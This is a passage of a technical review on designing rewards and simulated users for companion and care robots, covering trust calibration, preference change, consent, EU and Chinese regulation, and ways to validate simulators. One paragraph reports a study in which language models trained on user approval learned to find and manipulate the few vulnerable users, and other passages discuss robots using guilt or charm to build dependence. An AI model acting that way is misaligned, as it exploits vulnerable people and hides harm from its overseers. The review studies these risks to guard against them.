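A designer could instead reward trust that matches competence by penalizing any gap between the person's trust and the robot's success rate. This is better, but a planner could close the gap by making the robot less reliable, so accuracy needs its own reward. Trust and success rate also may not be on comparable scales. In the earlier example of the Beta model, trust in a robot that is right nine times in ten settles at 0.69, because failures count more than successes. A penalty on the gap would then reward the robot for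 using charm to raise trust by the remaining 0.21.

Penalizing the robot only when trust exceeds its competence avoids that problem, but gives the robot no reason to win over someone who distrusts it unfairly. Both versions require a separate success rate for each task, since a robot may be excellent with tablets and poor at judging moods. Someone also has to count the mistakes the user never noticed.

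### Whose preferences count

The case of the woman who lost touch with her friends is harder because her preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities cover the next θ as well as the next state s′.

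Tracking θ as a hidden state, as the trust planners do, lets the robot predict how she will change, but it doesn't determine which θ the robot should use to judge outcomes. The researchers compare eight ways to choose. The table applies them to the example, assuming that without the robot's company she would have kept preferring her friends.

| Whose judgement counts | Robot's choice over a year | Main weakness |
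|---|---|---|
| Hers in each month | Company | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Company | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Hers at the start | Friends | Can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| What hers would have been without the robot | Friends | No credit for helping her do better than that |
| Hers in each month, if the robot leaves her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Friends | May leave the robot little to do |
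| Hers this month, ignoring the future | Friends | Misses slow harm |
| One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer decides who she ought to be |
| All versions: none may be worse off than if the robot did nothing | Depends on how she values a silent robot | Often allows only doing nothing |

Most readers will want the robot to choose the friends, which seems to favour her judgement at the start. But the same numbers fit a different story. A recent widow wants to be left alone, a robot persuades her to join a lunch club, and after a miserable first month she loves it. Her judgement at the start would have kept her at home. Carroll and colleagues use their own examples to show that changing the story can reverse people's intuitions while the mathematics stays the same. So the numbers alone can't determine which version of her the robot should follow. This matters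 in practice because companion robots often arrive soon after a bereavement.

A robot that judges outcomes by the person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

Learning preferences from behaviour is also difficult because, as *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues, behaviour can create preferences. If a robot starts a conversation every evening and the woman answers, it may conclude that she likes to talk in the evenings without recognising that it taught her to like it.

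ParetoUD, the last rule in the table, is the safest, but Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find it too cautious and expect it to recommend inaction in most real situations. This is a slight overstatement, since the rule rules out inaction whenever another plan is better for at least one version of the person and worse for none. They are right, though, that such plans may be rare.

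Kanwal and Tran accept that a system will influence people and propose limiting how it does so. Their planner maximises an estimate of the person's wellbeing, using only policies that stay within certain limits. One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, such as wanting another chat with the robot tonight and wanting to remain a good friend. The planner measures this conflict at each step and must keep the total over time below a threshold. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not have preferred some readily available alternative.

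The second limit would not protect the woman in the example, because by the end of the year she would approve of what had happened. The first limit might protect her if the robot still had a record of what her friends meant to her. The proposal is an outline that includes no experiment, and someone would have to choose the thresholds.

A robot should give some changes of mind more weight than others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on AI systems that learn people's moral preferences, distinguishes considered changes, which a system should follow, from random variation, which it should smooth out. It adds that some people have not yet formed a settled view. If someone tells the robot "Leave me alone" on one bad evening, that may be noise, but if they say it every evening for a month, it is probably an instruction.

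A reward can also cause harm that average results don't show. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. These were text systems rather than robots, but if the same share of users were open to manipulation among the 900 ElliQs that New York has placed, that would be 18 homes, too few to show in an average satisfaction score.

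### What a designer can do

The simplest protection is a hard limit, such as three prompts a day or one hour of conversation. Anyone can check it, and the planner cannot exceed it to gain more reward. The limit can block a prompt that matters, so safety warnings need an exemption. It also doesn't control what the robot says. A planner limited to three prompts a day will look for the three most effective ones, which may include "I'll be lonely if you go out."

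The designer can therefore also rule out some routes of influence. The designer can forbid certain actions, including false statements, deliberate errors, appeals to guilt and discouraging contact with others. The planner can also treat the woman's wish for the robot's company as fixed when it compares actions, so that increasing that wish doesn't raise an action's score. In the example, the robot would then suggest a friend however far ahead it planned. The robot could still make her more attached by accident, and its planner would no longer detect this. Good changes made by the same route, such as giving a shy man more confidence, wouldn't raise an action's score either.

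Carers can catch some of what the rules miss. Once a month, a nurse or daughter could look at what the robot has been urging the person to do and compare it with how the person is living. This takes time that care homes lack, and it exposes private conversations. The reviewer's own interests may also affect her judgment. A resident who sits contentedly with a robot all day makes less work for the staff, so a tired carer might not see that as a problem.

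Goals that the user sets in advance give the reviewer something to check against. Before the robot arrives, the woman could write that she wants to keep ringing her friends and doing her own tablets for as long as she safely can. But she may later have good reasons to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. Holding Alice to her first instruction protects her from temptation but also puts her earlier wishes above her current ones.

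A reasonable compromise is to let the user change everyday requests immediately, but long-term goals only after a short period without the robot. A preference for its company that lasts through two weeks apart is better evidence of her own view than anything she tells the robot while she is using it. Someone who cannot cope without the robot would need a different check, such as a conversation with a person she trusts.

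For most homes, the best starting point is probably the user's own goals, with hard limits and a short list of forbidden tactics. This approach doesn't require an accurate model of how people change, which nobody has yet. The robot's reward should include trust only as a penalty for overtrust.

### What residents, carers and therapists want

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed 23 people about a robot that would remind nursing-home residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. The participants were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They first described what mattered to them at each step, then chose the three most important of 14 values printed on cards.

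Safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy came up, as expected, but so did calmness and collaboration, which earlier research had largely neglected. Calmness is easy to leave out of a reward. The robot's purpose includes getting residents to therapy on time, and a reward based only on punctuality would favor hurrying them.

The same paper describes earlier studies in which different groups prioritised different values. In focus groups in several countries, older adults and carers put autonomy first unless safety was at risk. When experts from the care and robot industries ranked the social benefits of care robots, they put technological innovation and the benefits for labour and health near the top and autonomy lower. Carers and medical staff also disagreed about a bathroom camera that detects falls. The medical staff wanted to respect a person's request to stop filming, while the carers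 thought they needed to watch to do their job.

This suggests that the person should decide, while she can, how much dependence is acceptable. It also suggests that a clinician should set minimum standards for tasks where mistakes are dangerous, such as taking heart medication, and that the manufacturer should not decide alone. Five residents in one study are too few to show how most people would use that choice.

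The academic literature on the ethics of these robots is much larger but gives less guidance. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and sorted their arguments into 60 broad topics. Many topics appear as both a benefit and a risk. For instance, a robot can make someone less dependent on other people but more dependent on a machine that may break. Deception leans more clearly towards risk, especially when a robot with a human or animal form is used with someone who has dementia. The review deliberately does not weigh these arguments against each other, so a designer still has to weigh them.

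### The difficulty of informed consent

Many of these concerns would matter less if people could agree to a robot's influence with full understanding, but Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that they can in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. People may not know what a social robot can do. For example, a robot that closes its eyes can still be watching through a camera elsewhere on its body. Even people who know this may respond instinctively to a face and a voice, just as filmgoers cry over characters they know are fictional.

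Berzuk and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own, and others in which people followed a robot's bad instructions, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. They acknowledge that researchers often stage such demonstrations to exaggerate the effect. Still, people seem to be poor judges of their own susceptibility. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), one of the two participants who found the robot unpersuasive had followed all three of its suggestions. The robot influenced what participants did without changing their overall attitudes to the topics.

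Delayed effects make consent harder still. On the first day, the woman agrees to live with a robot that has not yet learned how to influence her, and its designers cannot tell her exactly what it will learn. A year later she can judge from experience, but the robot may have shaped her judgement. Asking again every few months helps, particularly after a break. The request should also be specific, because she learns far more from "It will try to get you to walk more, and it will keep a record of when you say no" than from being told that the robot adapts to its user.

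### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Neither requires an intention to manipulate, since the effect is enough.

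The Act's introductory recitals mention harm that accumulates over time, which fits delayed effects. They also say that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation with the patient's explicit consent. Article 5 does not mention emotional dependence. If a robot slowly replaced a woman's friends, a regulator would have to show both a distorted decision and significant harm to prove a violation, which would be difficult if she were content.

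China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which address dependence directly, came into force on July 15, 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). City-Yuwa published the full text in Japanese translation as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They do not mention robots, but they appear to cover a companion robot that chats and comforts, and probably not one that only gives reminders.

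Several articles bear on the choice of a reward:

- Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
- Article 10 forbids providers to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
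- Article 15 requires clear risk warnings and guidance on healthy use for older people.
- Article 18 requires a prominent reminder that the user is dealing with AI if the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, and a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation to keep them.

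Article 10 comes close to regulating the reward, but the robot in the example would comply with its wording because the robot's goal was the woman's satisfaction, and isolating her was only the means. Article 8 fits the case better because it also covers conduct. The two-hour reminder would rarely apply to a robot like ElliQ, whose users talk to it in dozens of short exchanges a day. A provider who sees only usage logs may also never notice the signs of dependence it has a duty to respond to.

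According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, an earlier draft banned services that simulate family relationships for elderly users. The final text bans virtual relatives and partners only for minors, and encourages using these services as company for the elderly.

Fines are low, at no more than 200,000 yuan even when a violation harms someone's life or health, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service. Large companies responded before the rules took effect. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down the tools that let users of their chatbots create personalised companions.

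## Building simulated users

After choosing a reward and a list of forbidden tactics, a designer still has to find out how the robot will behave under them. Testing this on real people would take far too long. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, trained a therapy robot on 45,000 simulated sessions, which would take 123 years at one session a day. Liu and colleagues simulated 540,000 patient-weeks, or more than 10,000 patient-years, for each version of the ADAPT walking app they compared.

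Learning also involves mistakes, and a frail person should not be put through thousands of them. During training, Zhao and colleagues' program chose its actions at random at least one time in ten, so it would sometimes ask an upset patient a hard question.

A simulated user is a program that stands in for the person while a policy is trained or tested. Mistakes then harm no one, and years of interaction can be simulated quickly. But a robot can learn about a delayed effect from a simulated user only if the program includes that effect, so it matters whether the effect is based on measurements or on the developer's assumptions.

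### Rules written by experts

The simplest method is to write down how a person is likely to react. Zhao and colleagues' robot leads reminiscence therapy, in which people with dementia talk about their past with the help of photographs or other cues. The simulated patient has 18 possible states, which combine three kinds of reply, three emotions, and being confused or not. After each round the robot earns points for all three:

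| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | None: −2 | Irrelevant: 0.3 to 1.75 | Relevant: 0.75 to 3 |
| Emotion | Negative: −3 | Neutral: 1 | Positive: 2 |
| Confusion | Confused: −2.5 | | Not confused: 2 |

The robot gets more points for replies to harder questions. It gets 7 points when a cheerful, clear-headed patient gives a relevant answer to a difficult question, and loses 7.5 when the patient is silent, upset and confused. It also gains 15 points for finishing the session and loses 200 if the session ends early, about as many as it would gain from 29 perfect rounds.

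Every simulated session starts with a patient who is silent, calm and not confused. In each round, the robot either asks an easy, moderate or difficult question, repeats itself, explains, or offers comfort. The program then draws the patient's next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the present state and the robot's action. A session lasts up to 50 rounds. If bad moods or confusion persist, a fixed rule makes the robot offer a choice of topics.

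The simulated patient comes from a model that Yuan, Zhang and others published in 2021. Zhao and colleagues call the model's probabilities "empirical" but do not describe the data behind them, so readers cannot tell how much they rely on patient data rather than judgement.

One study compared a standard learning program with versions that also used a diagram of causes and effects, testing each method in 100 sessions. The version that relied less on the diagram over time learned faster than the standard program, but the standard program eventually earned about as much reward. Robots that kept following the diagram during the test did worse than the standard program.

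The researchers gave the language model GPT-5 one of the learned policies to act out. The policy looks sensible. It comforts a patient who is upset but not confused, usually explains when the patient is confused, and otherwise asks easy questions, with moderate ones only when the patient is cheerful, clear-headed and on topic. It never asks difficult questions, even though those can earn the most points.

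Two nurse practitioners who specialise in dementia reviewed the diagram and found that it agreed with what they knew about care. Their review is a reasonable check on plausibility, but an algorithm had extracted the diagram from simulated sessions, so the nurses were in effect reviewing the assumptions built into the simulator. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the method only in simulation.

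This simulator has no delayed effects, because nothing carries over between sessions. A woman who found Monday's questions humiliating would start Tuesday's session in the same state as everyone else.

Experts can add a delayed effect by writing another rule. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) uses a simulated phone-app user who receives at most one message a day for up to 50 days and may give up on the app. The program earns a reward of 0 for every day after the user gives up, so it loses 30 days of rewards if the user gives up on day 20. Training on this user therefore strongly discourages the program from annoying people. But the researchers set the numbers in the simulator by hand, so its results show how well a program handles that kind of fatigue, not how quickly real people tire.

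### Agent-based models of trust

An agent-based model simulates many individuals who each follow simple rules, and their interactions produce the group's results. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) presents one for workplaces. In its main scenarios, five people and five robots share a space and work through a stream of tasks.

Each simulated person has a level of trust from 0 to 100, along with stress, expertise, experience with robots and a general tendency to trust. Each robot has its own reliability, warmth, transparency and frequency of communication. The program advances one minute at a time. In each minute, people and robots look for tasks and work on them, robots may report to people nearby, and anyone close enough to see a result adjusts their trust. A typical run covers 2,000 simulated minutes, or about 33 hours, with no break for sleep.

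The paper's subtitle calls the model "empirically-validated". The evidence is a comparison with a meta-analysis by Hancock and others, which pooled earlier experiments to estimate how strongly various factors correlate with trust in robots. Kalluri varied each factor in the simulation and computed the same correlation:

| Factor | Meta-analysis (95% interval) | Simulation | Inside the interval? |
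|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.65) | 0.59 | Yes |
| Transparency | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.38 | Yes |
| Communication | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.41 | Yes |
| Warmth | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.34 | No |
| Collaboration | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.38) | 0.39 | No |
| Expertise | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.36) | 0.14 | No |
| Tendency to trust | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.15 | Yes |
| Experience with robots | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.06 | No |

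Four of the eight factors pass, and the simulation ranks the factors in roughly the right order. This is weaker support than "validated" suggests. The eight comparisons rest on only five published figures, because transparency, communication and warmth share one figure, and two other factors share another. Kalluri used the same meta-analysis to set the rates at which trust rises and falls, so the comparison is not an independent test. Experience with robots, the factor most relevant to effects that take weeks, has the largest error.

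Failures also reduced trust surprisingly little in the simulation. Kalluri set a failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success, yet over whole runs people lost only 0.31 points of trust for every point they gained. Kalluri attributes this to the rarity of failures and the ways trust can recover. For robots that are 90% reliable, rarity alone is enough to explain the result, since one failure for every nine successes gives a ratio of 1.5/9, or 0.17, close to the simulated 0.13. For robots that are 30% reliable, failures outnumber successes and the same calculation gives 3.5, but the simulation produced 0.53. Most of the trust gained in those runs must have come from something other than the robots' successes, such as their status reports.

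In one scenario, simulated people started with a trust of 70, worked with robots that were 40% reliable, and ended with an average trust of 73. Kalluri treats this as a warning about overtrust. It could equally be a fault in the model, because people in the experiments with drones and robot arms trusted a robot less after it failed. A planner trained on these simulated people might learn that mistakes hardly matter as long as the robot keeps talking.

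Kalluri drew on published averages to choose the rules for how trust changes over time. Kalluri acknowledges being unable to fully validate the shape of the trust curves, because laboratory studies usually report trust at only a few moments. Any result about slow changes therefore follows from the model's assumptions.

### Models fitted to trial data

The ADAPT simulator has much better foundations. Liu and colleagues built it from the app's earlier 12-week micro-randomised trial, which used two random decisions a day. This randomisation helps separate the effect of a suggestion on walking from the effect of having a good day.

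Of the 43 people who completed the trial, the researchers excluded eight with too little data and seven whose feelings about exercise were already so positive that they had little room to improve. They fitted a separate version of the simulator to each of the remaining 28. This leaves out everyone who dropped out and some of those who wore the wristband or answered surveys least. The app may have annoyed these people most.

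Each simulated patient has their own numbers for the equation that produces the weekly feeling score:

new score = constant + p × last score + q × recent steps + r × expected pleasantness + trend + noise

A simulated morning begins with the patient's steps over the previous two hours. The policy either sends a suggestion or does not. The program then simulates whether the patient opens the app and how many steps they take in the next four hours. The afternoon works the same way. The program also simulates whether the patient wears the wristband, whether they fill in the daily survey, and how pleasant they expect their next activity to be. At the end of the week it updates the score and the hidden usefulness of the app, and both affect the following week. The noise comes from the gaps between the fitted model's predictions and what each real patient did, so a simulated patient has good and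 bad spells much as the real one had.

#### Where the burden comes from

The delayed effect in this simulator is partly measured and partly assumed. Random assignment gave some weeks more suggestions than others, so the data provide some evidence about burden. But 28 people over 12 weeks provide little evidence about a small effect, so Liu and colleagues added assumptions about its direction.

The equations for steps and feelings are Bayesian, meaning they start with an assumption about each number and revise it using the data. Most of these assumptions are so vague that the data determine the result. But the assumption about how recent suggestions affect steps is a bell curve centred on −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives a 95% probability of harm before the trial data are used. The assumption that a suggestion itself increases steps is much weaker, with a starting probability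 of about 65%. The starting assumptions in the model of the app's usefulness also lean towards negative effects of suggestions on app use, wristband wear and surveys.

These are sensible guesses, and some guessing is unavoidable with so little data. But because they are guesses, if a policy learns to hold back in this simulator, that does not confirm that heart patients tire of suggestions.

The researchers also required that any change in usefulness shrink from week to week. Without this rule, some simulated patients would drift to absurd extremes over 36 weeks. As a result, the simulation cannot include a patient whose irritation keeps growing until he abandons the app.

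#### What the coverage figures mean

To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues ran each of the 28 simulated patients 100 times through weeks 2 to 12, with the suggestions that the real person had received. For each measurement they took the range that contained the middle 95% of the simulated values. They then counted how often the real value fell inside it:

| Measurement | Share inside the 95% range |
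|---|---|
| Weekly score | 92.7% |
| Steps in the next four hours | 89.9% |
| Expected pleasantness | 93.8% |
| App use, wristband and daily survey (average) | 97.7% |

These figures show that the simulator reproduces each person's usual level and ordinary variation. They are not enough to establish whether it reacts correctly to a suggestion, because a suggestion's effect is much smaller than ordinary variation.

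Suppose a suggestion raises steps by 0.2 on a scale where the usual variation is 1. A simulator with the right effect would have 95% of measurements inside its predicted range. The figure would be 94.9% for a simulator in which suggestions did nothing, and 94.5% for one in which they reduced steps by 0.2. A robot trained on the last simulator would learn that suggestions reduce steps, when they actually raise them.

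The highest figure in the table, for wearing the wristband, is the least informative because the outcome is either yes or no. If a simulated patient wears it in 84 runs out of 100, the 95% range for that day includes both outcomes, so the real patient's result always falls within it. App use and survey completion have the same problem in this check, and the simulator uses all three measurements to track burden.

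A new policy also makes the simulator predict situations outside its data. If an app decides 14 times a week, at random with even odds, whether to send a suggestion, a person gets between 4 and 10 suggestions in about 94% of weeks. A week with none happens about once in 16,000, and 12 such weeks in a row essentially never happen. Yet Liu and colleagues measured all their learning systems against an app that never sends suggestions, which requires the simulator to predict 36 weeks in a row without any.

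Another problem is that the trial covered only the first 12 of those 36 weeks. Liu and colleagues ran the simulator for the full period 8,400 times, with suggestions given always, never or half the time. Every run finished with finite numbers, though a few simulated patients got stuck near the limits of a scale. That rules out a numerical breakdown, but there were no real patients to compare with after week 12. If people typically lose patience with an app in the fifth month, the simulator cannot reflect that.

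### People played by language models

A language model can simulate a person from a written description instead of equations. The designer might describe "an 82-year-old widow who dislikes being told what to do", and the model generates her replies or predicts what she will do next. This is attractive for a robot that talks, since the other simulators cannot interpret what it says.

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested the kind of simulated user closest to what a planner needs. They used data from four studies of digital health programs, three on quitting smoking and one on mental wellbeing. They described a user's state and the program's action to five language models, which predicted the reward and the user's next state. In one case, the models had to predict how much effort a user would put into the next activity after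 receiving feedback from a human. This user thought preparing to quit was unimportant but felt confident of doing it.

Policies learned from these predictions beat simple baselines in simulations built from the real data. The models predicted about as well as human raters on the same task, but both were clearly worse than real behavioural data. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could also make a large difference. Albers and colleagues recommend such predictions as a starting point when no real data exist, which seems right.

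Predictions that look accurate one step ahead can be badly wrong over weeks. Suppose a daily reminder has a 2% chance of losing the user's goodwill, but the language model predicts 1%. After 60 days, 30% of real users would still have their goodwill, compared with 55% of simulated ones. The error is hard to detect beforehand. Albers and colleagues' study of human feedback had 2,326 observations for 24 combinations of state and action, or about 97 each. In a sample of that size, goodwill would typically be lost about once at the 1% rate and twice at the 2% rate.

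#### Comparisons with real people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of real and simulated users. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and judged them, which took 52 minutes on average. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using a profile that the person had supplied two years earlier. The human and simulated experiments each produced about 8,500 conversations.

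The simulated users ranked the chatbots much as people did, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people reproduce their own when asked again. They also chose different topics than people did, were too similar to each other, and were more easily influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. A designer could perhaps use them to choose between two greetings for a whole care home, but not to learn what one resident wants.

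Even a simulated user that perfectly copied these participants might not reliably predict delayed effects. People in the experiment preferred chatbots that flattered them more and tried harder to form a relationship with them. Kirk and colleagues warn that behavior people reward within an hour may harm them later.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people while a program learned their preferences over repeated interactions. They found hints of bias in the model's writing and judgement, and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 per group, who used a chatbot to complete set tasks. It concludes that the simulated users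 were unreliable substitutes.

GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may simulate users more realistically. But greater ability does not help with every role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that language models do well on test questions even when told to play struggling students. A model playing a man with dementia may likewise remember to take his tablets more reliably than a real patient would.

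*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a subtler flaw in experiments on these stand-ins. A language model fills in whatever the description of a user leaves out, and what it fills in can depend on the treatment. Suppose a designer tests a stern reminder against a gentle one on "a woman of 80". The stern reminder may lead the model to play a more forgetful woman, because stern reminders in its training text often went to forgetful people. The designer would then be comparing two women as well as two reminders. The paper's remedy is to ask the simulated users about their income, education, religion and other traits, and to adjust for the differences.

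#### Weeks of pretending

None of these comparisons reports how a simulated user and a real person change over several weeks. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, most research treats a model's output as a single trial and does not test whether the imitation gets worse over a long interaction. Real data for such a test are expensive but exist. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes two four-week randomised trials with chatbots, one on loneliness and contact with others and one on psychological dependence. It also describes a three-week trial of flattering chatbots and notes that people drop out of studies that require them to keep coming back.

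When a language model simulates the user, the source of a delayed effect is especially hard to trace. The model starts each session afresh unless the designer supplies a summary of the earlier ones. If the summary includes the robot's forty interruptions this week, the simulated widow will probably be annoyed, because people in the model's training text usually are, but if it omits them, she will be as patient as on the first day. Her fatigue therefore depends on assumptions in both the designer's summary and the training text, with no explicit rate for how fast it grows.

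### Measured or assumed

| Kind of simulated user | What goes in | Longest run | What researchers checked | Source of the delayed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules: therapy patient, Zhao and colleagues | 18 states and the probabilities of moving between them | One session of up to 50 rounds | Two nurses reviewed the causal diagram | None included |
| Agent-based model: robot teams, Kalluri | Rules for trust, stress and work | About 33 hours | Correlations with trust, 4 of 8 inside published intervals | Assumed, using published averages |
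| Fitted model: ADAPT app, Liu and colleagues | 12 weeks of data from 28 patients | 36 weeks | Coverage of the same patients' data, 89.9% to 97.7% | Partly measured, with its direction mostly assumed |
| Language model: chatbot users, Kirk and colleagues | Profiles of 530 people | One sitting | Rankings and individual judgements against the same people | None tested; over weeks it would come from the prompt and the training text |

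Of these, a model fitted to a randomised trial is best for a robot that will live with someone for months, because it is the only one in which real people's reactions to earlier prompts could correct the modeller's assumptions. Most home robots have no such trial, but a robot could supply the data by randomising a few of its choices, and its designer could borrow the structure of the ADAPT simulator.

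Designers should treat the strength of the delayed effect as unknown and train the robot on several versions of the simulated user, each with a different strength. Liu and colleagues did some of this by building one variant with a stronger burden and another with a stronger benefit. A robot designer should go further and include simulated people who never tire of prompts, people who tire within a week, and people who come to enjoy them. A policy that works tolerably well for all of them is safer than one that works very well for only the version the designer believed was right.

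Language models are most useful for finding faults that show up immediately. They can reveal, before a robot meets real people, that it misunderstands a refusal or talks over someone who is crying.

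## Testing whether a simulation predicts real people

A simulated user can talk like a real person but respond to reminders in a way no real person would. Realistic responses matter more for planning than realistic speech, because the robot chooses between actions by comparing their predicted effects. Designers usually check these predictions against records of past care, but a simulation can reproduce those records perfectly and still predict the effects of the robot's actions incorrectly.

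### Carers prompt most on bad days

Suppose carers record each day whether they prompted a resident to go to lunch and whether she went. Half of her days are bad, and the carers can tell at breakfast whether a day is bad. They prompt her on 80% of bad days and 20% of good ones. The table shows how often she goes to lunch, using invented numbers for good and bad days.

| | With a prompt | Without a prompt |
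|---|---|---|
| Good days | 90% | 80% |
| Bad days | 50% | 30% |
| All days in the carers' records | 58% | 70% |
| All days if a coin toss decides whether to prompt | 70% | 55% |

Prompts help on both good and bad days, but they seem harmful in the records because four out of five prompted days were bad. A simulator trained on records that omit whether each day was good or bad would reproduce the 58% and the 70% exactly, but a robot trained in that simulator would learn not to prompt.

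The probability in the records is P(Y | h, a), the chance of response Y given the history h and the fact that action a occurred. A planner needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the chance of Y if the robot sets the action to a. The two are equal if h includes everything that influenced both the carers' choice and the result. Here, a daily note of whether she was having a bad day would be enough, but a robot's log rarely includes what a carer noticed. Choosing the action by coin toss removes the problem because the choice no longer depends on how she looks.

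*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes the same difficulty in intensive care, where the sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that are only partly recorded. A policy can therefore score well on historical data without improving care.

Simulated users played by language models have a related fault, since changing the robot can also change which person the model plays. *The Illusion of Intervention* proposes a simple check. After the conversation, the researcher asks the simulated user about something the robot could not have changed, such as her citizenship. If the answers differ between two versions of the robot, the simulated people differ too. Adding general traits such as income and education to the user's description sometimes made the difference larger, while adding details closely related to the topic often reduced it.

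Another check is to hide the action from the simulator and see whether its predictions get worse. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) applied this check to simulators that predict the results of drug trials, using data from 7,207 trials. For yes-or-no outcomes, a simulator trained on the trial registry had 21% less squared error than a trivial guess, but 12% more than a copy trained without any information about the drug. The simulator had learned what usually happens in such trials but nothing useful about the treatments. The language model Claude Sonnet 5, which read the trial plans, had 20% less error when given the drug information than when it was withheld.

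A robot designer could test whether a simulated user has learned how prompts affect people by training a second one without the record of prompts. If the second predicts people's behaviour equally well, there is no evidence that the first has learned what prompts do. The comparison needs a lot of data because a single prompt explains very little of the day-to-day variation in behaviour.

### An audit of 113 works

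Researchers rarely test these predictions directly. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, October 2026) audits 113 works from 1999 to 2026 on social world models, which predict how someone else will respond to an action. Of these, 106 had a main evaluation that Jiang and Wang could classify.

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What the other party thinks or feels now | 25 |
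| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a real person responds to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

For a test of prediction, Jiang and Wang also required a forecast that used only information available when the action was chosen, and a score comparing that forecast with the person's response. Only two of the nine in the last row met this requirement, and both had chosen the actions at random. All nine came from robotics or tutoring. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 works that used language models and found none that qualified.

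Five of the others had partial evidence. One of these predicted people's trust in a robot from outcomes that were not yet available when the robot chose its action. The drone test of the Beta model has the same limitation, because the model received each success or failure before it predicted the trust rating.

The audit has limits. Language models proposed the first classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed them all. The second author checked only the decisive cases, without seeing the first author's codes, and agreed on seven of the nine grades. Jiang and Wang widened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample, but did not add or remove any works when they did. Both successful cases turned up only in a late search for such studies, so the earlier searches could easily have missed more. Outside the language-model works, the audit would not count a qualifying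 test in a secondary experiment. Two out of 113 is therefore not an estimate for the whole field, but it is low enough that a designer should not assume a published simulator has passed such a test.

### The two direct tests

The older of the two tests used *Refraction*, a computer game in which children split laser beams to learn fractions. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used data from 11,300 players. Six times per game, the game had picked the next topic at random from the permitted ones. The researchers fitted models with between 5 and 20 hidden states and tested how well each predicted the behaviour of players whose data had not been used to fit it.

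Prediction improved up to 20 hidden states, but the estimated reward of the resulting policy peaked at 10 and then fell. A model's prediction score rises with every detail it gets right, including details that do not affect the choice. Mandel and colleagues give the example of a tea-making robot that predicts the exact temperature of lukewarm water, when it only needs to know whether the water is boiling. A simulated user could likewise predict a woman's small talk well but be wrong about how soon she will switch the robot off.

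The researchers estimated the fall in reward from the random data rather than running every policy live. They did test the best policy on new players, in a comparison of four policies with 500 players per policy. It earned 32% more reward, measured in topics completed, than either a random order or the order chosen by the game's designers.

The other direct test concerns trust in a robot. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2020) recruited 32 people with an average age of 24. Participants watched a mobile robot with an arm do household tasks, and a self-driving car in virtual reality. They saw two demonstrations of each machine, randomly chosen to be both successes or both failures. Before and after the demonstrations, they rated how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

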